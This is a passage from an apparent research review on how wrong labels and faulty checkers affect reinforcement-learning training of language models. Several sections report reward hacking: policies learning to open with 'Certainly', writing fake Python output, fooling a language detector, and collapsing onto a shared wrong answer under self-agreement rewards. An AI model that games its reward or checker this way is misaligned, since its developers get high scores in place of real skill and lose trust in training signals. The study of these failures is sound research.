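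The equation fits the speeds less well. At the model's starting accuracy, it implies that the decline at J = −0.1 should begin about 15 times more slowly than the climb at J = 1, but the model lost almost all its accuracy within the same 1,410 steps. The researchers suggest that part of the mismatch comes from scoring cut-off rollouts as zero, which adds false negatives and lowers the true J below its intended value.

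Even when errors are random, J alone doesn't determine how much damage they do. In the two runs at J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to the final stage of training, where, in their equation, the share of wrong answers shrinks with the square of time if there are no false negatives, and only in proportion to time otherwise. That would favour the run with only false positives, but that run did worse.

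The standard deviation offers a better explanation. When only 12.8% of answers are right and the only errors are false negatives, rewards are rare, σ is about 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. When the only errors are false positives, most answers earn a reward, σ is about 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. These figures assume very large groups. With eight rollouts per group, most groups in the false-negative run contain no reward, and the gap is only about a quarter larger than in the false-positive run. By the same formula, the false-positive run has the larger gap once the policy is right more than half the time. So false positives should do more harm than false negatives on problems that the policy usually fails, and those are the problems for which developers need experts.

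### How correct labels elsewhere help

A wrong label stays the same every time the policy attempts the problem, so the error it causes isn't random. With the label 300, no right answer earns the reward, so n is 1. Half the wrong answers do earn it, so f is 0.5 and J is −0.5. With the label 450, no answer earns the reward, so n is 1, f is 0, and J is 0. An active wrong label makes J negative on its own problem, however good the other labels are. If the policy learned each problem separately, it would eventually give the wrong answer to every problem with an active wrong label.

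The model doesn't learn each problem separately, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. If other counting problems have correct labels, training on them rewards rollouts that add back the overlap. This makes the model more likely to add it back on the mislabelled problem too, and so to answer 400.

Yang and colleagues observed this in training. They mislabelled half of their 800 problems and tracked how often the policy's most common answer was the true one. Early on, accuracy rose at a similar pace on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. With active wrong labels it passed 60% on both, and with inactive ones it passed 70%. Later the correctly labelled problems kept improving while the mislabelled ones fell behind. (Their method, Online Label Refinement, uses the early period to find and replace suspect labels.)

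Their theorem gives a condition for this early improvement. It follows the ratio between the policy's probability of the right answer and its probability of the wrong answer on the label. Let ρ be the noise rate, here the share of labels that are wrong. Let G<sub>c</sub> and G<sub>n</sub> be the average size of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. The last quantity, γ, measures how much an update towards the right answer on a correctly labelled problem also favours the right answer on a mislabelled one. Formally, it is a lower bound on the average dot product of the two gradients, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make each right answer more likely. The logarithm of the ratio then changes at each step in proportion to:

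γ(1 − ρ)G<sub>c</sub> − ρG<sub>n</sub>

The first term is the help from correct labels, and the second is the pull of the wrong ones. They balance at a critical noise rate:

ρ<sub>c</sub> = γG<sub>c</sub> ÷ (γG<sub>c</sub> + G<sub>n</sub>)

Training favours right answers on the mislabelled problems if the share of wrong labels is below this rate, and favours the wrong labels if it is higher. If the advantages are equally large on both sets of problems, the critical rate is 50% when γ is 1, 33% when γ is 0.5, and 9% when γ is 0.1. Correct labels therefore offset wrong ones much better when the problems in a training set call for similar methods.

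The theorem assumes small training steps, ignores clipping, needs enough rollouts to estimate the advantages well, and covers only the early phase. It also assumes that γ is positive and that the policy is initially more likely to give the right answer than the labelled wrong one. The counting problem fails this last condition, since 300 is more common than 400 from the start. Any mistake that annotators and the policy both tend to make is likely to fail it too. Yang and colleagues don't report a value for γ, so the formula gives a reason to expect a critical rate but not its value for a particular training set.

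It also suggests why the improvement stops. As the policy masters the correctly labelled problems, more of their groups contain only right answers, and every answer in such a group has zero advantage. G<sub>c</sub> therefore shrinks, which lowers the critical noise rate. Meanwhile, mislabelled problems on which the policy still gives mixed answers keep pushing it in the wrong direction. A noise rate that was tolerable at the start of training may therefore be too high later.

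### When more training doesn't repair the damage

Random errors slow training without lowering final accuracy only under conditions that real training often doesn't meet, such as unlimited time. A developer with a fixed computing budget stops at a fixed step, and a slower run will have reached a lower accuracy by then. Gupta and Joshi count this as one of the two main reasons random errors reduce final accuracy in practice.

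The other is the penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the share of wrong answers settles where the reward and the penalty balance, instead of falling towards zero. The balance depends on J. Suppose the old model is wrong 75% of the time and the penalty's coefficient is a tenth of the step size. In the two-answer equation, the share of wrong answers settles at about 11% with a perfect reward and about 19% with the earlier error rates of 0.2 and 0.1. Random errors therefore change the end point here, and further training won't remove the difference.

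To improve, the policy must also give the right answer sometimes. If p is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, because there is no right answer to reinforce. Improvement can also be slow when right answers are rare. With η at 0.1 and perfect rewards, the policy takes about 170 steps to reach one success in four on a problem it initially solves once in a hundred attempts, and about 600 steps on one it initially solves once in a thousand. Noise lengthens these times, so the hardest problems in a training set may contribute nothing before the training budget runs out.

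Models also differ in ways that J doesn't capture. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed every reward on some of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still learned well with 40% of the questions reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J averages 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Reversing a question's rewards makes J −1 on that question and leaves it at 1 on the others, so the outcome may depend on how well learning transfers between questions in each model. That would fit Yang and colleagues' account, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

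Errors can also cluster within a group of rollouts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers that found a correlation of 0.53 between failures on the same problem, although some of that correlation may only reflect the problem's difficulty. If the checker rejects the right answer in all eight rollouts because of how the answer is written, having eight rollouts instead of one does not reduce the error.

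### Errors that follow a pattern

The theory's most fragile assumption is that the error rate stays fixed throughout training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and as systematic if it also depends on what the answer contains, such as a format or a keyword. Random errors keep the same rate because the policy can't learn to cause them. But it can learn to cause or avoid systematic errors, and then f, n and J all change during training.

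The experiments used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always check correctly. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. Later runs used a checker with particular faults deliberately built in.

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, even when they were extreme. One checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector misclassified. Both policies could still earn the reward, but only with right answers. If no right answer can earn the reward, as when a checker rejects every answer in a whole subject, the policy learns nothing about that subject.

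Systematic false positives were much more harmful. One checker accepted wrong answers close enough to the true value. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so almost all rollouts earned the reward and learning stalled. Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word, kept most of its sound arithmetic, and stopped improving at 64.3% (Gupta and Joshi). When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker, because the policy had started writing Python-like code that was never run and then making up the output.

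The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that rollouts containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. Suppose three rollouts in the counting problem contain a trigger word. If two are right and one is wrong, the conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 3, or +0.96. If all three are wrong, it is −0.58.

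To test the idea, the researchers did many training runs, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm, because the genuine rewards discouraged them.

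An error rate measured before training can't capture any of this. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted nearby answers and restricted it to accept only those on one side of the true value. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, particularly for OLMo. Errors on both sides had probably kept the policy's answers roughly centered on the true value, while errors on one side pushed them steadily away. These results all come from simple arithmetic with deliberately planted faults, so the size of the effects may not carry over to harder tasks. Gupta and Joshi reach the same general conclusion about the structure of errors, but note that nobody has yet produced a theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

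Wrong labels usually give the policy less to exploit than a faulty checker does, because no single response will match the wrong answers to a thousand different problems. But the policy can exploit labels that repeat the same mistake. If an annotator forgets to add back the overlap in every counting problem, a policy that does the same earns the reward on all of them, and correctly labelled problems of other kinds may do little to discourage it.

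Model-generated labels are especially likely to have this fault. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems labeled with that same model's own wrong answers. These labels were active almost by design, since the model had already produced them. Zhu and Kang also tried adjusting the rewards for label error rates, on data in which half the labels were wrong. This barely helped, even though they supplied the true rates, because an overall rate doesn't identify the problems on which J is negative, which are the ones that need a different label.

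When all the labels were wrong, the policy's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its answers also became less varied, so it had fewer chances to find correct ones. A developer watching only the reward would have concluded that the run with wrong labels was going better.

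## How much accuracy do wrong labels cost?

The accuracy lost to wrong labels ranges from almost nothing to more than the model gained from training, and it depends at least as much on how the labels are wrong as on how many are. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, replacing a tenth of the labels in a mathematics training set with a model's own wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and replacing all of them lowered it by about 10. Reversing rewards at random did much less harm in earlier experiments, which led some researchers to treat accurate labels as a secondary concern.

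### Reversed rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. The model scored about 5% on MATH-500 before this training. Its best score was 75.9% with no rewards reversed and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the problems. At 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness, training failed.

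The researchers changed the rewards but not the labels, so this test differs from training on a faulty answer key. In the counting problem from the first section, the wrong label 300 rewards only the annotator's mistake. A reversed reward gives the same reward to 300, 401, 500 and 600, so it discourages the right answer without favoring any particular wrong one.

The training schedule also softened the effect. At 128 problems per step, the 150 steps that the paper plots cover at most 19,200 problems, about a third of the set. The model would therefore rarely have seen the same problem twice, which left little chance for repetition to reinforce the error in a reversed problem. When 40% of problems push the model towards wrong answers and 60% towards right ones, the average push still favours right answers, at a fifth of its normal strength.

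Another experiment in the same paper makes the 72% less impressive. Lv and colleagues dropped the answer check and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to". Its best MATH-500 score was 70.2%, although the score later fell because the model kept reopening finished arguments until it ran out of space. So most of the rise from 5% didn't require information about which answers were right. Correct answer-based rewards scored 5.6 points higher than phrase rewards, and reversing 40% of them removed 3.8 of those points. These are best scores from fluctuating curves, so the ratio is rough, but the reversals seem to have removed much of the gain that depended on labels.

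Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 when 30% of its rewards were reversed. It was weaker than Qwen even with correct rewards. Lv and colleagues consider the collapse of limited interest because developers are unlikely to use a model that reasons poorly. But developers buy expert labels for problems that their models usually fail. On those problems, even a strong model may respond to label errors more like Llama did on contest mathematics than like Qwen did.

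Training also tolerated fewer errors on open-ended requests, where a second model scored the responses. Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well with a scorer that was 75% accurate as with one that was 85% accurate, but clearly worse with one that was 65% accurate.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Zhu and Kang report gains of up to 24 points from training on labels that were supposed to be entirely wrong. Taken at face value, these results mean that correct labels supplied only about a quarter of the benefit of training.

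The gains did not carry over well to other models or newer tests. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. Researchers have offered several explanations for the gains, some of them compatible.

One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test questions before, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. In the test that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If a model has memorised a test, a little training with almost any reward may be enough to make it start recalling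 the answers.

Shao and colleagues themselves pointed to clipping to explain why random rewards can help. Clipping limits each update in proportion to a word's current probability. With an allowance of 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a word at 85% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the limit favours what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes working through problems in the style of computer code, which happens to help it.

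*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. As Gupta and Joshi summarise its argument, the bias from clipping is too small to serve as a learning signal, and the gains also appear in models outside the Qwen family. The paper argues that clipping under random rewards acts mainly by changing how varied the model's outputs are. It also reports that none of its training sets is among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence against contamination, because the concern is that the model had already memorised the test problems, which it could have done whatever problems it later trained on.

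Still, contamination can't be the only explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic. Random rewards helped both models on some kinds of logic task that they already handled well, but didn't meaningfully improve Llama on mathematics or either model on the hardest logic problems. The gains varied with how well the model suited the task before training.

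*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with strings of random tokens, leaving no problem to solve or answer to remember. It trained OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on these strings, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After 500 steps, the models trained with and without the instruction differed sharply in accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that the prompt alone can draw out useful behaviour, some of which the random updates happen to reinforce.

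When a benchmark score rises under bad rewards, the rise is therefore poor evidence that labels don't matter, because part of it would have happened without labels. The accuracy lost to wrong labels is the gap between a run with correct labels and an otherwise identical run with wrong ones, preferably measured on problems newer than the model.

### Labels that turned out to be right

To measure that gap, Zhu and Kang first checked whether the wrong labels in *Spurious Rewards* were really wrong. The labels were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to DeepScaleR problems, and a program had marked these answers as incorrect. In a random sample of 20, 8 were correct.

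They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer it could find for each problem, a program compared the supposedly wrong label with that list, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed because of differences in notation. The researchers inspected 100 of the results by hand, added the errors they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the check on a new sample. The final 100 contained no errors, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3%. If GPT-5 Pro mistakenly lists a wrong answer as valid, it does little harm, because discarding a label that really is wrong only makes the set smaller.

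The procedure removed 16.4% of the labels, or about 2,500, and left the 12,769 described earlier. The true share of wrong labels may be higher. At a rate of 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more wrong labels only about 1% of the time.

So the earlier experiment on "100% wrong" labels had included some 2,500 correct ones. These could explain much of its gains, because correct labels on some problems help the model on others. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, even 80 correct labels among 720 that the model never matched accompanied a rise of more than 11 points.

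Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes through data with only wrong labels. It scored lower than the same model trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, an easier contest that leads to AIME. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and on some tests it did up to 5.6 points worse. Training on random whole numbers as labels was worse still, and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training.

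Averaged over the tests, the loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no share of wrong labels is safe. The loss at 10% is too small to support that by itself, because the models answered each question only once. Chance alone moves a score on 500 questions by about two points, and two years of AIME have only 60 questions, so each one is worth 1.7 points. The steady decline across the whole range is stronger evidence than any single step in it.

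Pass@1 also understated the damage. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model when each had one attempt, but fell up to 6.1 points behind when they had several. It had become more consistent on a narrower set of problems. Its answers to AIME questions were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens compared with 1,343 after training on correct labels.

Zhu and Kang next tested whether a better algorithm could make up for bad labels. With half the labels wrong, they tried five alternatives to plain GRPO:

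- Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and a similar adjustment for the length of the answer.
- DAPO discards groups in which every rollout earned the same reward, and allows probabilities to rise further than they can fall.
- TIS (truncated importance sampling) corrects for small differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them.
- SAPO adapts the clipping limit during training.
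- PGFC is the adjustment for known error rates described in the previous section.

None of the five methods beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. They didn't raise pass@k either. Each method addresses a weakness of GRPO without identifying which labels are wrong.

### What annotators' real mistakes cost

A model's wrong answers are a convenient substitute for human errors, but human errors may be rarer, subtler or more repetitive. Zhu and Kang tested the effect of human errors directly, using the 600 BIRD database questions they had corrected. They trained five models on the original labels, 62% of which needed correction, and again on the corrected ones. The models ranged from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They used a version of BIRD's 498-question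 test in which Arcwise had corrected 161 questions, because errors in the test would have made the comparison less reliable.

Models trained on the original labels were between 5.7 and 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on corrected labels, and the larger models lost accuracy too. PGFC didn't reliably help here either, and models trained with it on the original labels were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind. Of the label-error experiments described here, this one is closest to a developer's actual choice because it compares the same questions with and without the annotators' mistakes.

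The loss is also large relative to the error rate. With 62% of the labels needing correction, the models lost about as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did with every label wrong. One likely reason is that each model went through the 600 questions, mistakes included, ten times. Another is that annotators may have repeatedly misread the same kind of ambiguous question, which gives a model a pattern to learn. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how closely the models' readings of ambiguous questions matched those of the people who corrected the test.

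### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a more reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP set, each with three automated tests, and measured the share of tests that its programs passed on 90 other problems. For each training problem, they reversed every test result for all 16 rollouts with a chosen probability. They did three to six training runs at each noise rate, while most studies in this field report one or two.

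| Groups reversed | Change in best score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.2 | −5.9 to +3.5 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

Best scores overstate the accuracy of every run, so Plesner and colleagues also averaged accuracy at two fixed points late in training. This average was 89.0% with correct rewards. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% noise and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. But the interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it covers only the variation between training runs, not the choice of 90 test problems. Despite the paper's title, Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a general threshold below which errors are harmless.

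The more important limit for the question of labels is that the errors changed each time a problem came up. At 48 problems per step for 260 steps, the model trained on each problem about 33 times, and the researchers decided afresh each time whether to reverse the results. At a rate of 20%, a typical problem had the wrong rewards six or seven times, whereas a wrong label would have been wrong all 33 times. The experiment therefore models a checker that fails occasionally, and it provides little evidence about the effect of a faulty answer key.

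Even random errors did more harm when they were spread across individual rollouts than when they affected whole groups. When the researchers reversed 10% of individual rollouts, Qwen3-8B's best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole groups over the same period. GLM4-9B, from another developer, showed a similar difference. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Late in training, many groups contain only right answers. Reversing a whole group leaves all 16 rewards equal, so every advantage is still zero. If each reward has its own 10% chance of being reversed, 81% of those groups will contain at least one false rejection. When a group contains exactly one, that correct answer gets an advantage of −3.87.

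Plesner and colleagues also ran a small experiment on science questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on the 198 in the Diamond subset. The best scores were 60.0% with correct rewards and 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of groups. Each setting had a single run, and training with correct rewards had raised the score only six points from 54.0%, so there was little gain for wrong labels to reduce.

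When a language model judge replaced the automated tests and predicted their results, its errors followed a pattern. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The scores given by the smaller judge kept rising as the true scores fell. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a model worse than before training, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

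In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, random error rates of 20% and 50% mostly just delayed learning, unlike the systematic false positives in the previous section. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, in which OLMo finished at a lower level when half of its right answers were rejected at random.

### Accuracy at each noise rate

Yang and colleagues compared inactive and active wrong labels at five noise rates. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base after ordinary GRPO training on 800 problems. "Maths" covers six tests, and "Other subjects" covers three tests of science and general knowledge, in which the model had no training.

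| Labels wrong | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Before training, the model scored 24.8% in maths and 27.7% in the other subjects. The table shows how accuracy changes with the number and kind of wrong labels. It can't show the total accuracy lost to them, because no run in the comparison had every label correct.

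Raising the share of inactive labels from 10% to 30% lowers the maths score by 5.8 points. Raising it from 30% to 90% lowers the score by only another 2.5 points, although the number of correct labels falls from 560 to 80.

In the middle of the range, the kind of error makes little difference in maths but a larger one in other subjects. At 70% wrong, active labels left the model 1.8 points behind inactive ones in maths and 8.0 points behind elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi report a similar loss from work by Cai and colleagues, in which training with a noisy checker cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a school science test, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Studies that test only the subject of training may therefore understate how much bad labels reduce accuracy.

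A larger training set with the same share of errors recovered some of the loss. With half the labels wrong, training on 4,000 problems instead of 800 raised the maths score from 35.5% to 37.8% for active errors, and from 36.1% to 40.5% for inactive ones. Both scores stayed below the 44.5% the model reached after training on 800 problems with 10% inactive errors.

### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error explains most of the apparent contradictions. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes. The argument is persuasive, and the training schedules strengthen it. Random errors average out if the model sees each problem once, or sees it many times with new errors each time, but a wrong label stays the same at every pass.

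The starting model matters as well. A model that already solves most of the problems can improve through better formatting and more consistent use of what it knows, and it can do that with poor rewards. A model that seldom succeeds has few right answers to reinforce. This would account for the gap between Qwen and Llama on mathematics, and for the failure of both on hard logic problems in *Mirage or Method?*

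Under some training settings, even random errors can greatly reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random reversals lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

The measured loss also depends on the test. Scores on MATH-500 can rise a lot even when a model learns nothing from the labels, particularly if it is a Qwen model that may have seen the questions. Zhu and Kang compared noise rates and found that the accuracy loss with every label wrong was 8.6 points on MATH-500 and 11.4 on the harder AIME. They also tested on AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after their model's final update, so memorised answers can't explain the whole gap.

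### Disagreements that remain

With 10% of labels wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, while Yang and colleagues found that active wrong labels lowered accuracy by 6.3 points more than inactive ones. The kind of error doesn't explain the gap, because both teams used wrong answers that the model itself produces. Yang and colleagues had a much smaller training set and kept replacing the wrong labels to match the model's latest mistakes, but neither team tested whether those differences account for the gap. This is the most awkward disagreement for developers, because 10% is a realistic error rate for a set that someone has already checked.

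Labels that the model rarely matches also gave conflicting results. Training on random whole numbers left Zhu and Kang's model below its starting level, yet Yang and colleagues' model gained 11.4 points with 90% inactive labels. The explanation in the previous section would fit both results: Zhu and Kang's model was rewarded when it accidentally matched a random number, and there were no correct labels to offset those rewards.

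Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all answers to a question together because they believed that reversing individual rewards would only slow learning. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing individual rewards did more harm than reversing a whole group's. The teams' different algorithms could explain this, since Lv and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare each reward with the rest of its group. But Plesner and colleagues did only one or two runs with individual reversals for each model.

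Researchers also disagree about whether a checker should above all avoid accepting wrong answers, or should maximise Youden's J, which counts false acceptances and false rejections equally. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the first view, but that paper's current analysis no longer supports it. In the relevant experiment, one random draw per group decided whether all failures became passes, and another decided whether all passes became failures. If only one of these flips occurred, every rollout in the group got the same reward, so the model learned nothing about correctness from it. Swapping the two error rates leaves the result unchanged, so the experiment can't show which kind of error is worse. Rad and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for the first view, because false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J, but it covers only one model and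 one task.

All these results rest on a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central findings come from a single training run. Zhu and Kang's database experiment is the main exception on size, and it is also the only one of these experiments to train on mistakes that human annotators made. The mistakes that experts make in hard mathematics and science, where labels cost the most, may do more or less harm than the mistakes tested in these experiments.

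## How much is lost by training on fewer correct labels?

Training on fewer correct labels lowers accuracy only slightly when the model learned the subject well in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In mathematics, Qwen models trained on 8 problems did almost as well as the same models trained on 2,048. Other models and subjects needed hundreds of problems. The reduction in labels is also smaller than it looks, because most of the researchers who reported it used more than a thousand labels to choose a much smaller set of problems.

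### Eight problems or two thousand

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made the comparison between 8 and 2,048 problems in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science, and computer-generated puzzles they call graph tasks. They first dropped every problem that the starting model solved in none or all of 16 attempts. They then drew random sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 problems from the rest, each spread evenly across difficulty levels. The largest graph sets had only 882 problems for Qwen and 256 for Llama. Every run had 496 updates of 64 problems each, so a problem in a set of 8 came up 3,968 times and one in a set of 2,048 came up 15 or 16 times.

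The size of the training set made almost no difference to Qwen in mathematics. Llama needed at least 512 problems in mathematics and science before it improved much on unseen questions, and Qwen also needed larger sets for the graph tasks.

Rahman and colleagues connect these differences to reward saturation. They count a run as saturated at the first step where its average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value. The table covers runs on 8 problems. For each subject, it gives the gain on one test, in percentage points, and how far ahead a run on the largest set was at the same step, averaged over the subject's tests.

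| Subject | Model | Saturation step | Gain by then | Lead of the largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | −1.1 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 10.8 | −0.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 16.9 | 1.1 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| Graph tasks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 19.8 | −1.8 |
| Graph tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

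The last column understates the benefit of extra problems. By step 55, Llama had made fewer than two passes through the 2,048 mathematics problems, while the run on 8 problems had almost nothing left to learn from. Larger sets gave better results later. In science this happened after saturation, even where the early gains had been similar, so the finding that 8 problems are nearly enough applies mainly to Qwen in mathematics.

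Saturation shows only that a model has learned to answer its training problems. To explain why Qwen also got better at other problems, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model grade reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the working in a rollout supports its final answer. In mathematics, Llama's working supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did, which suggests that Llama was memorising answers. Llama's rollouts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety wasn't the problem.

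Faithfulness separated the models clearly only in mathematics. In science, every model's reasoning nearly always matched its answer, and in the graph tasks Qwen and Llama scored about the same. A combined measure, the variety among faithful rollouts only, fits all three subjects, but with so few models it could fit by chance.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

Rahman and colleagues also tested the models with wrong labels, replacing a share of the labels on 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, which makes these errors active. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most combinations of model and subject stayed close to their accuracy with correct labels. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama got worse in those subjects once 50% of labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph tasks. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost identically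 at every error rate.

These results are more reassuring than the steady losses Zhu and Kang found, but the two are partly compatible. The 1.5-point loss they found with 10% of labels wrong would still count as "close". The filter may also have limited the losses. It kept only problems that the starting model sometimes solved, so training always had right answers to reinforce on the correctly labelled problems.

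A third set of runs used no labels. Rewarding a model for its own confidence eventually ruined its accuracy in every case. Rewarding agreement with the majority of its own answers worked only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With the same reward, Qwen2.5-3B improved at science but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions, including one where its working had already reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams. All its rollouts agreed on 0, so they all earned the full reward.

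The models that learned from 8 problems were generally also the ones that learned despite wrong labels. So if a model learns poorly from a small set, its developer can't count on it to learn well from a larger, less accurate one.

### Preparing a model to learn from few labels

If weak preparation causes the failures, better preparation should prevent them. Rahman and colleagues tested this in mathematics with Llama-3.2-3B. They gave some copies of the base model further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned all the copies to imitate solutions to 43,500 problems. Half of the copies were fine-tuned on full reasoning traces, and half on only the finished solutions. They then trained each copy using reinforcement learning with 8 problems, with 70% of labels wrong, or with majority voting.

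Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, combined with the extra pretraining, produced the largest gains in all three settings, and Llama's reasoning supported its answers more often. Without the extra pretraining, fine-tuning on traces produced modest gains with 8 problems or majority voting, and none with wrong labels. Fine-tuning on finished solutions helped only with wrong labels and after the extra pretraining, and the gain was small. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model either didn't improve or got worse.

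This is better evidence than the comparison between Qwen and Llama because the researchers changed the preparation but used the same underlying model. But they tested only one small model in one subject, and the traces contained about four times as much text as the finished solutions.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on 1,209 problems. Every update used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts each, so the method needs fewer labels but not less computation.

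Training on another problem, about the wind pressure on a sail, did almost as well, with an average of 35.0%. Its label, 12.8, was slightly wrong, because the answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. Correcting the label made no clear difference. When Wang and colleagues changed it to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the best MATH-500 score fell from 74.8% to 57.0%. When they changed it to a huge number that the model never guessed, the best score was 64.4%. So even with a single problem, a wrong label did more harm if the model sometimes gave that answer than if it never did.

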